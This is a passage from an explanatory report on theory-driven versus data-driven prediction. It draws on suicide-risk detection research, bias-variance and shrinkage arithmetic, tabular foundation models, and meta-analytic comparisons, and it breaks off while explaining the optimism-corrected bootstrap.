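# Theory-driven and data-driven prediction: what each gains and loses, and whether to combine them

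## What is the difference between theory-driven and data-driven prediction?

Prediction means estimating something unknown, such as whether a patient will relapse or whether it will rain tomorrow, from things already known. A predictive model is a fixed rule that turns measurements into a number or a yes-or-no answer. Theory-driven and data-driven models differ in how the measurements, and the way the rule combines them, are chosen. In a theory-driven (top-down) model, designers use a theory of what they are predicting to set the inputs or the form of the rule in advance. In a data-driven (bottom-up) model, an algorithm searches past cases for patterns associated with the outcome, and the designers assume very little beforehand about what matters.

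Suicide research uses both kinds of prediction. *A direct comparison of theory-driven and machine learning prediction of suicide* (Schafer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) describes theories that trace suicide to one factor or a small set, such as hopelessness. Data-driven models usually rely on machine learning, which typically searches many variables, measured in many people, for the combination that predicts best.

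### The vocabulary

*Deep neural networks detect suicide risk from textual facebook posts* (Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, 2020) provides examples of most of the terms. The researchers collected 83,292 Facebook posts from 1,002 American adults, covering up to a year for each person. The participants also completed the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard screening questionnaire.

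| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | A quantity that the model uses as input | The average length of a user's posts |
| Label | The recorded outcome that the model learns to predict | "Yes" for a user who reported at least a wish to be dead |
| Training data | The cases that fix the model's adjustable numbers | 701 of the Facebook users |
| Test data | Cases held back to check the finished model | 151 other users |
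| Embedding | A list of numbers that stands for a text, with no readable meaning for each number | 1,024 numbers for each post |
| AUC | The chance that a random case gets a higher score than a random non-case | At 0.62, the at-risk user scores higher in 62 of 100 such pairs |
| Sensitivity | The share of real cases that the model flags | It flags 80 of 100 at-risk users: 80% |
| Specificity | The share of non-cases that the model leaves alone | It leaves 80 of 100 other users unflagged: 80% |
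| Base rate | The share of the population with the outcome | 361 of the 1,002 users were at risk: 36% |
| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged people who have the outcome | It flags 10 people and 4 are at risk: 40% |

The remaining 150 users were for tuning the model's settings. The test users have to stay out of both steps, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise the cases it has been fitted to.

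An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is a convenient summary, but it leaves out the base rate, and the base rate does a lot of work once somebody has to act on a prediction:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If a model has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, 69% of the people it flags are at risk at the Facebook sample's base rate of 36%. Ophir and colleagues also used a stricter label, "high risk", for people who reported a method, an intention or a plan. 13% of the sample met it, and at that base rate 37% of the people flagged would be high risk. In a population where 1% are at risk, only about 4% of the people flagged would be, even though the model distinguishes people at risk from others equally well in all three settings.

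### One task, four models

Suppose a researcher wants to predict suicide risk from what people post online. There are at least four ways to build the model, and they differ in how much the researcher decides.

The first is a score built from a theory's constructs, which are concepts that researchers cannot observe directly and must measure through indicators. A natural choice is the theory in *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (Van Orden, Witte and colleagues, 2010). According to the theory, people come to want to die when they feel that they do not belong ("thwarted belongingness") and that they are a burden on others ("perceived burdensomeness"), and have lost hope that this will change. They can act on the desire only if they have also acquired the capability for suicide, which develops as repeated painful or frightening experiences reduce their fear of death and raise their tolerance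 for pain.

Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces Through the Lens of Interpersonal Theory*, applied this theory to 59,607 posts from a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. They wrote seed phrases for each construct, such as "belief of burden on family" for burdensomeness, and turned phrases and posts into embeddings. They assigned a post to a construct when the similarity between the two passed 0.60, and counted posts that combined all three risk factors as the most dangerous. People chose the constructs, the seed phrases, the threshold and the rule for combining constructs, but some of the model came from data. A language model trained on other text determined which phrases count as similar, and an algorithm pulled further phrases out of the posts already assigned.

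A prediction can use a theory's constructs but lose its rule for combining them. The review *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* explains that, in this theory, an attempt requires both an active desire to die and capability. Adding up ratings doesn't capture that requirement, because high ratings on some constructs can make up for a zero on another. If two users are rated from 0 to 10 on burdensomeness, lack of belonging and capability, and one scores 9, 9 and 0 while the other scores 6, 6 and 6, both total 18. Multiplying the ratings gives 0 for the first user and 216 for the second, which fits the theory. Many studies nonetheless put the constructs into a regression, a formula that gives each input a weight and adds the results, and let the data set the weights. *Childhood trauma and suicidal behavior risk* entered burdensomeness and belonging together, and only burdensomeness kept a link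 of its own with risk, so theory picked the inputs and the data more or less discarded one of them.

The second model counts words from a theory-based list. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on online counselling, uses a lexicon by Grimland and colleagues with more than 4,000 phrases in 20 categories. Its burdensomeness category draws on the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire, and its depression category on another clinical questionnaire. Raw counts would be higher for people who write a lot, so *Detection of Suicidal Ideation on Social Media* divides each count by the total length of the user's writing. Five burdensomeness phrases in 2,500 words, for instance, become 2 per thousand. Researchers choose what is on the list and how to count it, and they may then use data to estimate how much weight each category should get.

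Real posts can also shape the list itself. For a Chinese suicide dictionary, Lv, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Creating a Chinese suicide dictionary for identifying suicide risk on social media*, had eight researchers pick candidate words from 4,653 posts on the platform Weibo and from two existing dictionaries of emotional words. But counting words ignores context, whatever words are on the list. When Ophir and colleagues searched the posts of 33 at-risk users for variants of "suicide", "kill" and "die", they found 72 mentions, of which only one was directly about suicide. A typical mention was "my back is killing me".

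The third model is a regression on embeddings. Ophir and colleagues used ELMo, a language model that gives a word different numbers depending on the words around it, and averaged the results first over each post and then over each user. Every user thereby became a single list of 1,024 numbers. A logistic regression would compute

log-odds of risk = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀₂₄x₁₀₂₄

where each x is one number of the embedding and the data set each b. Nobody has told this model that burdensomeness matters, or that it exists. A person still chose the language model, the averaging, the additive form and the label. There is one more choice that is easy to miss: with 1,025 weights and only 701 training users, countless sets of weights would fit the training labels perfectly, so the analyst has to impose some preference among them, usually for small weights.

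The fourth model is a neural network trained from raw posts to outcome. A regression on embeddings takes the embedding as given, but here training also adjusts how the model represents words. Shimgekar and colleagues built small networks of this type for a preliminary step, recognising things like loneliness. One layer turns each word into 64 numbers, another processes the words in sequence, and further layers reduce the result to a single value between 0 and 1. If such a network were trained on suicide-risk labels instead, it would be about as data-driven as the task allows, because people would supply only the posts, the label, the layout of the network and the measure of error, and training would determine everything else. The direct model that Ophir and colleagues tested falls between the third and fourth designs because it uses a network instead of a regression but takes ready-made embeddings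 as input. Its AUC was 0.62 for general risk and 0.63 for high risk.

### Three points where theory can enter

Theory can shape what researchers measure, how they represent it, and the form of the function from input to output. These choices are fairly independent of one another.

Measurement affects even the most data-driven design, because the labels have to be measured too. García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?*, reviewed 18 models and found that some took their labels from questionnaires and others from people who had read and judged the posts. Judging posts can be difficult. *Characterization of time-variant and time-invariant assessment of suicidality on Reddit using C-SSRS* discusses a user who mentions past suicidal tendencies while comforting somebody else. Under the Columbia scale's categories this counts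 as suicidal ideation, so the researchers added a category for supportive users. The predictions of a network trained on such labels will reflect the choice of whether to separate these users.

The word list and the embedding differ in representation. In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) describes an older case, a 1970s project he worked on to detect chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra (records of the weights of a molecule's fragments). The team first studied what marks chlorine leaves in a spectrum and used that knowledge to write 1,500 yes-or-no questions. An algorithm then used 25,000 compounds to learn which questions to ask and in what order. The resulting decision tree was right 95% of the time on 5,000 other compounds, both for those with chlorine and for those without.

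The multiplied score is one example of a choice about the function's form. *A review of mechanistic learning in mathematical oncology* (Metzcar, Jutzeler and colleagues, 2024) gives another from cancer research. A modeller can assume that a tumour grows exponentially and fit a curve with very few adjustable numbers, or fit a network with thousands to the same series of measurements.

Theory can enter a model in three places, and to a greater or lesser extent at each, so the difference between theory-driven and data-driven prediction is one of degree. Metzcar and colleagues likewise treat purely knowledge-driven and purely data-driven models as the extremes of a continuum. Probably no model in practice is at either extreme. Even averaging over a user's posts, for example, assumes that order and timing do not matter, so two desperate posts from last night count the same as two from eleven months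 ago. A person fixes some part of every model in advance, and "data-driven" is best read as a claim about how much they fixed.

### Where the contrast comes from, and what it is not

People often trace the debate to the psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), though Meehl asked a slightly different question. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, restates it as whether an expert using judgement or a statistical rule predicts better when both have the same fixed data and a short list of possible outcomes. Meehl separated the kind of data from the way of combining them, and asked only about the second. His answer, that the rule usually does at least as well, has held up. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*,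 counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 were about even and 8 favoured the clinician. Recht argues that this result is true almost by definition, because a rule that maximises average success on past cases will be hard to beat on average over similar future ones.

This does not show that data beats theory, however, because the content of a mechanical rule can be decided top-down. In the earliest study that Grove and Meehl describe, the sociologist Ernest Burgess predicted in 1928 how 3,000 prisoners would fare on parole by counting how many of 21 factors were in each prisoner's favour. Expert opinion supplied the factors, and nobody fitted any weights.

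Breiman drew a different line, between two cultures of statistics. One assumes that a particular random process produced the data, such as a linear regression with noise, and estimates its parameters, while the other treats the process as unknown and judges an algorithm by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and thought it had misled them, because their conclusions describe the model's mechanism, which may be nothing like nature's. This division is closer to the one between theory and data but not the same, because a linear regression run out of habit is a "data model" in Breiman's sense and may contain no theory of the subject. Judea Pearl, known for work on causal inference, recalled in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"* (2020) that he at first took Breiman to be separating descriptions of data from causal,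 subject-matter models of how the data arise.

People tend to confuse this distinction with three others. The easiest to separate from it is the one between simple and complex models. Theory-driven models can be simple, like Burgess's tally, or complex, like some models in biology that contain thousands of metabolic reactions. A data-driven model can also be simple, such as a regression with two inputs and fitted weights.

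Both theory-driven and data-driven models can be easy or hard to interpret, so interpretability doesn't define the difference between them. A construct like burdensomeness has a meaning that the 417th number of an embedding lacks, but a short decision tree learned from data is also easy to read. Metzcar and colleagues warn against assuming that knowledge-driven models are always easy to interpret. Once many equations feed into each other, finding out which parameter is responsible for what requires separate analysis.

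*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) distinguishes explaining from predicting. A theory holds that one construct causes another through some function, for example that feeling like a burden leads to a desire to die. Researchers can't observe the constructs directly, so they use a statistical function that links measured stand-ins, such as questionnaire answers. To explain, they need that function to match the causal one as closely as possible, but to predict new cases well they can rely on an association, whatever its cause. Explanatory work also tests hypotheses on data already in hand, whereas predictive work looks forward. A "wrong" model can even predict better than the true one, because estimating the true one from limited data adds error.

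The two goals often line up with the two kinds of model, which causes confusion. Schafer and colleagues point out that in the suicide literature, theories are meant to explain causes and machine learning is meant to predict accurately, and that studies of the theories do not normally check their results on separate test data. But a researcher can also judge a theory's constructs purely by how well they predict. Shmueli recommends this as a way to compare rival theories, and reports that it was rare in one field. Of 1,072 articles in two leading information-systems journals, 52 made predictive claims and seven did the modelling or testing properly.

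### "Hybrid model"

Fields differ in what they call a "hybrid model" of theory and data. *ASAS-NANP SYMPOSIUM* (Ellis, Bode and colleagues, 2026), a review of modelling in animal nutrition, says the term usually means joining machine learning to equations for a biological mechanism. One model may supply inputs to the other, the two may run side by side, known laws may constrain the machine-learning model, or a machine-learning model may estimate one part of the equations from within them. Ellis and colleagues reserve "mechanistic learning" for the last arrangement, while Metzcar and colleagues use it for the whole field. In psychiatry, which has few equations to join, Itani and Rossignol (2020), in *At the Crossroads Between Psychiatry and Machine Learning*, use the term "theory-guided data science" and include cases where a clinician helps to select the features.

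From here on, a hybrid model means any model in which theory fixes some part (the inputs, the form, the starting point or the constraints) and the data fix the rest. This includes Breiman's chlorine tree, a regression on theory-based word counts, and a second network by Ophir and colleagues that works from posts through personality, psychosocial risks and psychiatric disorders to suicide risk. Because the definition is so broad, calling a model a hybrid tells readers little unless they also know which part theory fixed.

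## When should prior theory make a prediction better, and when worse?

Using theory to fix part of a model in advance makes the result less sensitive to chance patterns in the sample, but also to real patterns that the theory missed. Whether this improves prediction depends on how wrong the theory is and how much data there is. In simple cases, one can calculate exactly whether it does.

### Bias and variance

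Suppose many researchers each draw a sample of n people from the same population and fit the same kind of model. Their predictions for any one new person will differ, because their samples differ. The variance of the method is how widely those predictions scatter around their own average. The bias is the gap between that average and the ideal prediction, which is the true average outcome among people with the same measurements. Shmueli gives the standard formula for the error on a new case:

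expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the variation in outcomes among people with identical measurements, and no model can remove it. The other two terms make up the excess error, which depends on the choice of model.

A theory-driven model with few adjustable numbers has little variance, but whatever the theory leaves out becomes bias, which more data won't reduce. A flexible model has little bias, but it has to estimate many numbers from the same sample, so its variance is small only when the sample is large. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) applied this reasoning to neural networks in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* and suggested that the fundamental difficulty was representation more than learning itself. Theory can inform the choice of representation.

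### A worked example

Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of 50 independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, plus noise with variance 1. A theory that includes only one of these features is nearly right if the squares of the other 49 true weights add up to only 0.04.

Leaving out a standardised feature with weight β costs β² on average, so the theory model has a squared bias of 0.04. Each weight that a model estimates from n cases adds 1/n of variance. The theory model estimates one weight, while the flexible model estimates all 50 and leaves nothing out, so their excess errors are:

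theory model: 0.04 + 1/n

flexible model: 50/n

These are equal when 49/n = 0.04, or n = 1,225. The theory model does far better with 200 cases (0.045 against 0.25) and far worse with 10,000 (0.040 against 0.005). If anything, the formulas understate the flexible model's error at small sizes, because they assume that the features are exactly uncorrelated within the sample. With 200 cases, chance correlations would raise that error from 0.25 to about 0.34.

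The example also illustrates Shmueli's point that a wrong model, here the theory, can predict better than the true one. If the 49 small weights are equal, the square of each is 1/1,225. Adding one of those features to the model removes 1/1,225 of squared bias and adds 1/n of variance, so it improves prediction only when n is above 1,225.

### Starting from the theory and correcting it

A hybrid can estimate all 50 weights, leave the theory's weight unchanged, and shrink the 49 corrections by multiplying them all by the same factor c, between 0 and 1. This method is called shrinkage. The hybrid is the theory model when c = 0 and the flexible model when c = 1.

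Shrinking leaves out a share (1 − c) of each true correction, so the squared bias is 0.04(1 − c)². It also scales down the estimation error of the corrections. Unshrunk, they have a total variance of v = 49/n, which becomes vc². The theory's own weight adds 1/n as before:

excess error = 0.04(1 − c)² + vc² + 1/n

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives 0.04(1 − c) = vc, and therefore:

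best c = 0.04/(0.04 + v)

lowest excess error = 0.04v/(0.04 + v) + 1/n

| Cases (n) | Theory model | Flexible model | Best c | Hybrid with the best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.045 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.039 |
| 1,225 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.50 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.89 | 0.0045 |

The hybrid beats both models because the lowest point of the error curve lies between c = 0 and c = 1. Raising c slightly above 0 removes about 0.08c of squared bias and adds only vc² of variance, which is much smaller when c is tiny. Similarly, lowering c slightly below 1 removes more variance than it adds in squared bias. The hybrid halves the error at 1,225 cases, where the two models are equally good, but cuts the better model's error by only about an eighth at 200 cases and a ninth at 10,000.

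Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the general case for this approach of allowing any solution but preferring some to others. In one experiment, Wilson fitted three polynomials to problems of varying complexity, with training sets of varying size: one with terms up to x², one with terms up to x¹⁵, and one with terms up to x¹⁵ and a penalty that was larger for higher powers. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the others throughout. Wilson also describes work on molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate. A network with only a preference for that symmetry did as well as one that had it built in. Where a symmetry held only approximately, the preference did much better than building it in.

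### The best amount of shrinkage is unknown

But the formula for c contains 0.04, a number that nobody who needs the formula knows. A bad guess can add more error than the best hybrid would have removed. At 200 cases, the hybrid beats the theory model only if c is below 0.28, and c = 0.5 gives an excess error of 0.076, well above the theory model's 0.045. At 10,000 cases, c has to be above 0.78 to beat the flexible model, and c = 0.5 more than doubles that model's error. The hybrid beats both models for every c between 0 and 1 only at the crossing point.

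The data can be used to estimate c, but a sample too small to estimate the corrections precisely is also too small to estimate c precisely. The squares of the 49 fitted corrections add up, on average, to 0.04 + v, so subtracting v gives an estimate of the theory's squared bias. At 200 cases, that sum typically varies by about 0.057 from sample to sample, which is more than the 0.04 being estimated. In roughly a quarter of samples, the estimate would be zero or negative, and the hybrid would drop every correction. In about one in six, c would be above 0.28.

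Clinical data show the same thing. In *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) predicted patients' blood pressure a year ahead and estimated a shrinkage factor, which pulls predictions towards the average patient. Across 1,000 resamples of the data, 95% of the estimates lay between 0.77 and 1.18 with 262 patients, and between 0.43 and 1.21 with 50. They conclude that shrinkage improves predictions on average but is least reliable in small samples, where it is most needed.

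*To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) describes two datasets of 100 people that differ in one person's outcome. The usual tuning method, which tries many strengths of shrinkage and keeps whichever predicts held-out cases best, chose the weakest available strength for one dataset and the strongest for the other. In the paper's simulations of small or sparse datasets, the strengths that tuning chose were negatively correlated with the best ones. Fixing the strength in advance, based on a rough idea of how large effects could plausibly be, worked better. So a researcher may need prior knowledge to choose both the starting point and how far the data should move the estimates from it.

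The weights also don't all have to shrink by the same amount. *Think before you shrink* (2023) compared ordinary shrinkage with a version that penalizes a treatment's effect separately, much as the hybrid above exempts the theory's own weight from shrinkage. When the simulated effects were all the same size, the separate penalty was useless, but it reduced accuracy very little.

### The theory as a prior belief

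Shrinking towards a theory is the same as using the theory as a Bayesian prior, a belief held before seeing the data. Suppose a researcher believes each correction is probably near zero, expressed as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². After n cases, the best estimate under that belief is the fitted correction multiplied by τ²/(τ² + 1/n). If τ² is 0.04/49, or 1/1,225, the multiplier is n/(n + 1,225), which equals the best c, so the theory in effect counts as 1,225 extra cases.

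The prior can come from ordinary subject knowledge. Šinkovec and colleagues tested one that assumes a 95% probability that a predictor multiplies the odds of the outcome by a factor between 1/4 and 4, which translates to a variance of 1/2.

Now suppose the theory is much worse than the researcher believes. The squares of the 49 corrections add up to 0.4, ten times the assumed value, but the researcher still gives the theory as much weight as 1,225 cases.

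| Cases (n) | Flexible model | Hybrid, overconfident in the theory | Hybrid with the right weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| 1,225 | 0.041 | 0.11 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0088 | 0.0049 |

The overconfident hybrid is worse than ignoring the theory at all three sizes. With the right weight, now about 122 cases, even this poor theory helps slightly, so the damage comes more from overconfidence in the theory than from its being wrong. More data will eventually correct an overconfident prior, but not a theory that the designer has built in as a fixed constraint, whose excess error here would stay above 0.4 however much data were added. The physics in a weather model may deserve a very large weight, while a psychological theory with a mixed record may deserve a small one.

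### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others published in the 1990s, imply that no algorithm, however good, can do without a prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings. An algorithm predicts whether each bowl will be tasty from the earlier ones. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Each algorithm is always right in one history, always wrong in another, wrong once in each of three others, and wrong twice in each of the remaining three. If all the histories are equally likely, every algorithm is right half the time on average, including one that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

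The no-free-lunch theorems do not imply that all algorithms are equally good in practice. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out, treating all histories as equally likely amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future, and in such a world nobody could learn anything. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, calls the equal weighting a tool for proofs, not a description of the world. He concludes that an algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is applied to. It remains true, as a weaker result, that no method taking only data as input can succeed on every problem that some other method could learn, and every such method has some bias.

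However, that bias can be a general preference for simple or smooth patterns rather than a theory of the subject. *The No Free Lunch Theorem* (2023) argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, that neural networks happen to suit that structure, and that the theorems may therefore restrict practice very little. The theorems establish that a prior must come from somewhere, but they don't show that a psychologist or a physicist has to supply it.

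### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case against building in expert knowledge. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Many chess researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge helped at first in each field, but progress then leveled off, partly because researchers planned as if computing power would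 stay constant.

In the worked example, too, the theory model is ahead early, but its error can never fall below 0.04. The hybrid's error can, because its prior carries less weight as cases accumulate, so the lesson applies more to rigid constraints than to starting points. The arithmetic leaves out Sutton's further objection that expert knowledge complicates a method and takes time that researchers could have spent on scaling. Even so, the modern vision systems that Sutton praises retain some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image. That structure may also prove unnecessary, since Wilson reports that transformers, a network design without this constraint, can after training respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks do.

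Experiments that vary the amount of data also find that theory helps less as data grow. *Cognition‐Enhanced Machine Learning for Better Predictions with Limited Data* (Sense, Wood and colleagues, 2021) predicted mistakes by users of the language app Duolingo with an algorithm that combined many small decision trees. One version received ten features recording the time since earlier practice, and another received two summaries of that history from a theory of memory. The theory helped mainly when training data were limited. With all 2.3 million training answers, the AUC was 0.8538 with the theory and 0.8530 without it. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) found the same pattern for choices between gambles. Starting from theory cut the error from 0.039 to 0.016 with 1% of the training data, but made almost no difference with all of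 it.

One reply to Sutton is that many high-stakes problems never leave the early stage. More computing power lets a Go program generate more games, but it doesn't add patients with recorded outcomes. The number of records can also overstate how much information they contain. In a logistic regression with small effects, the information about a weight is proportional to n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of records and p is the base rate. A million records with 100 deaths contain about as much information on each weight as 400 records in which half the people died. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* describes an old rule of thumb in medicine that required at least ten outcome events for every number estimated in the model. Under that rule, a model with 50 weights needs data on at least 500 deaths, regardless of how many survivors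 are recorded.

### Pretraining as a substitute for theory

Pretraining complicates this reply. Developers first train a network on a large body of other data, and the network then needs fewer examples of the problem at hand. The algebra of the hybrid also works when the starting point isn't a theory. Suppose a pretrained model supplies starting values for all 50 weights, and their squared distances from the truth add up to b. The same derivation gives a lowest excess error of bu/(b + u), where u = 50/n. With little data, the starting point closer to the truth gives better predictions. At 200 cases, the excess error is about 0.010 if b is 0.01, and 0.11 if b is 0.2, compared with 0.039 for the hybrid that starts from the theory.

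The clearest test case is the tabular foundation model, a network that makes predictions from tables of features and outcomes. Developers usually train one on millions of synthetic tables. For each table, a program randomly generates a process for producing data and draws the table from it, and the network learns to predict the missing outcomes. A user then supplies a real table, and the network predicts new cases in a single pass without changing its weights. *TabClustPFN* (2026) describes TabPFN, the first widely used model of this type, as approximate Bayesian prediction in which the randomly generated processes are the prior, which TabPFN learned from about 130 million synthetic datasets.

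*TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models have overtaken ensembles of decision trees, long the standard choice for tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) describes a model that ranks first on several benchmarks, although tuned conventional networks still do better on very large tables and on some tests with new groups or later periods. So a generic prior can work very well without any theory of medicine or psychology.

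It is less clear that such a prior solves the problem of rare events. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks and measured how far each model's predicted risks were from them. TabPFN-3.5 was equivalent to a penalised logistic regression in 44 of 48 main scenarios. It was better in the other four, which all had 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events. A good prior should matter most when there are so few events. But Ebrahim's margins were wide, and in 12 scenarios even a model given the true risks counted only as equivalent. In 1,000 randomly drawn designs, the three foundation models tested were better than the regression by more than the margin in 25% to 38% of cases and worse in none. But with 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, no fitted model passed all of Ebrahim's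 basic checks for closeness to the true risks in more than half of the samples.

People still choose the prior. *From Synthetic Priors to Model Behavior* (2026) reconstructed the table generators behind four of these models and found clear differences between them, and Prior Labs tuned its generator towards wide and grouped tables. Other fixed choices can do the same kind of harm as an overconfident theory. TabICLv2's developers set a constant that makes its predictions more extreme. Ebrahim found that with 3,000 patients and a true event rate of 3%, the model's average predicted risk was only 2.3% to 2.4%. In scenarios with the same number of patients and an event rate of 10%, changing the constant removed about half of the model's error.

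Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, suggest that these models work largely by finding relevant examples in the user's table and combining them. If so, pretraining teaches them how to use evidence but very little about any particular subject. Large language models can also learn from examples in their input, as *When Does Small Data Work?* (2026) points out, but their training text covers particular subjects too. A language model trained on clinical papers may have absorbed the interpersonal theory of suicide along with its rivals and a good deal of folklore. Pretraining would then bring in theory through the data, in an unknown mix, and it would be hard to judge how much weight to give that mix against a few dozen real cases.

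## Which approach has predicted better on the same problem?

Either approach could predict better in principle, so direct comparisons matter. Suicide research has reported one of the widest gaps between the two, and critics have since examined that evidence closely.

### The headline result for suicide

Schafer and colleagues pooled 330 effect sizes from 124 studies that predicted suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. Of the effect sizes, 264 were for constructs from four families of theory and 66 were for machine-learning models. They compared the two groups using the odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome among people who have a risk factor, or whom a model flags, divided by the odds among everyone else. A factor that carries no information about the outcome has an odds ratio of 1.

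| Outcome | Theory-based predictors | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | 2.87 | 13.84 |
| Suicide attempts | 1.4 | 99 |
| Death by suicide | 1.1 | 17 |
| All outcomes | 1.74 | 18.09 |

By a common approximation, theory's odds ratio of 1.74 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.59, and machine learning's 18.09 to about 0.87. Among the theories, the family that includes the interpersonal theory did best, at 2.41, while biological theories did no better than chance, at 1.04. Small studies with weak results often go unpublished. When Schafer and colleagues adjusted for this, the odds ratio fell to 1.05 for theory but only to 17.18 for machine learning.

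### Single constructs against whole models

However, this comparison represented theories by individual constructs, not as complete theories. Schafer and colleagues included any variable related to a theory and used its unadjusted association with the outcome, so a study of hopelessness contributed only that variable's association. An effect size for one construct doesn't test how the interpersonal theory combines several. The machine-learning models, by contrast, generally combined dozens of inputs.

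The number of inputs could explain much of the gap. If k independent predictors are equally strong, then approximately:

ln(combined odds ratio) = √k × ln(single odds ratio)

Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, found that machine-learning models of suicide used 26 risk factors on average. For 26 independent predictors with an odds ratio of 1.74 each, the formula gives a log odds ratio of √26 × 0.554 = 2.82, or a combined odds ratio of about 17. Adding up 26 standardised scores with equal weights would therefore almost match the machine-learning figure. Real risk factors overlap, so they would achieve less, but the comparison still cannot separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of having more inputs.

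The odds ratio also depends on units. If hopelessness raises the odds by a factor of 1.1 for each point on a 20-point scale, the odds at the two ends of the scale differ by a factor of 6.7, but a study may report only the 1.1. A model that sorts people into "high risk" and "low risk" doesn't have this problem, because its odds ratio compares the two groups directly.

Schafer and colleagues also used different entry rules for the two approaches. Theory studies had to be longitudinal, meaning that they measured the predictor first and the outcome later. Because there were few machine-learning studies, the review also included cross-sectional ones, which identify people who are suicidal at the time of measurement. Machine learning's overall odds ratio was higher in longitudinal studies (35.82) than in cross-sectional ones (16.45), seemingly because the mix of outcomes differed. More than half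 of the longitudinal estimates were for attempts, while all but one of the cross-sectional estimates were for thoughts. For suicidal thoughts alone, the odds ratio was 16.61 in cross-sectional studies and 11.28 in longitudinal ones. The uneven rule therefore inflated machine learning's result for suicidal thoughts somewhat, but even its longitudinal odds ratio was far above theory's 2.87.

A more serious problem is that Schafer and colleagues treated effect sizes from the same study as independent. The 66 machine-learning estimates came from 18 studies. Only five covered attempts, and they supplied all 27 estimates behind the odds ratio of 99. Estimates from one hospital's records share its patients and quirks, so they contain much less information than the same number of estimates from separate studies. The reported confidence interval for attempts, 69 to 143, is therefore much too narrow.

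Corke and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They counted only deaths by suicide, and included only predictions that combined at least two clinical risk factors or relied on a clinician's judgement. Across 102 models covering 20 million people, the pooled odds ratio was 7.7. It was 11.6 for machine learning (confidence interval 6.0 to 22.3) and 4.7 for clinicians (2.1 to 10.9). The differences between types of model were not statistically significant, and they call the superiority of machine learning unproven. Most of the models were "exploratory", meaning that researchers tested them on the same data they had used to fit them. That should favour flexible methods, which makes the lack of a clear advantage for machine learning more informative. But the study compares ways of combining risk factors, and many of the conventional models had also chosen their factors by searching the data.

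### How a model can pass validation on noise

Some of the machine-learning results were also inflated by how researchers checked them. Jacobucci and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Inflated Prediction Performance*, point out that many studies reporting an advantage for machine learning had used random forests together with the optimism-corrected bootstrap. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. The optimism-corrected bootstrap uses all the data for both fitting and checking a model. It estimates how much testing the model on the data used to fit it overstates its performance, then subtracts that amount.

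Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that no feature predicts anything and the true AUC is 0.5. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Fit a forest to all the data and measure its AUC on the same data. If the trees are deep enough, the forest memorises everybody's label, and the AUC is close to 1.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample: pick people at random, putting each one back after picking, until the sample is as large as the original. Some people appear several times and others never. On average, the sample contains 63.2% of the original people.
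3. Fit a new forest to this sample and measure its AUC there. This is also close to 1.
4. Measure the new forest's AUC on the original data. This is supposed to show how it would do on new people.
5. Subtract the result of step 4 from that of step 3, average the difference over many bootstrap samples, and subtract this average (the "optimism") from the AUC in step 1.

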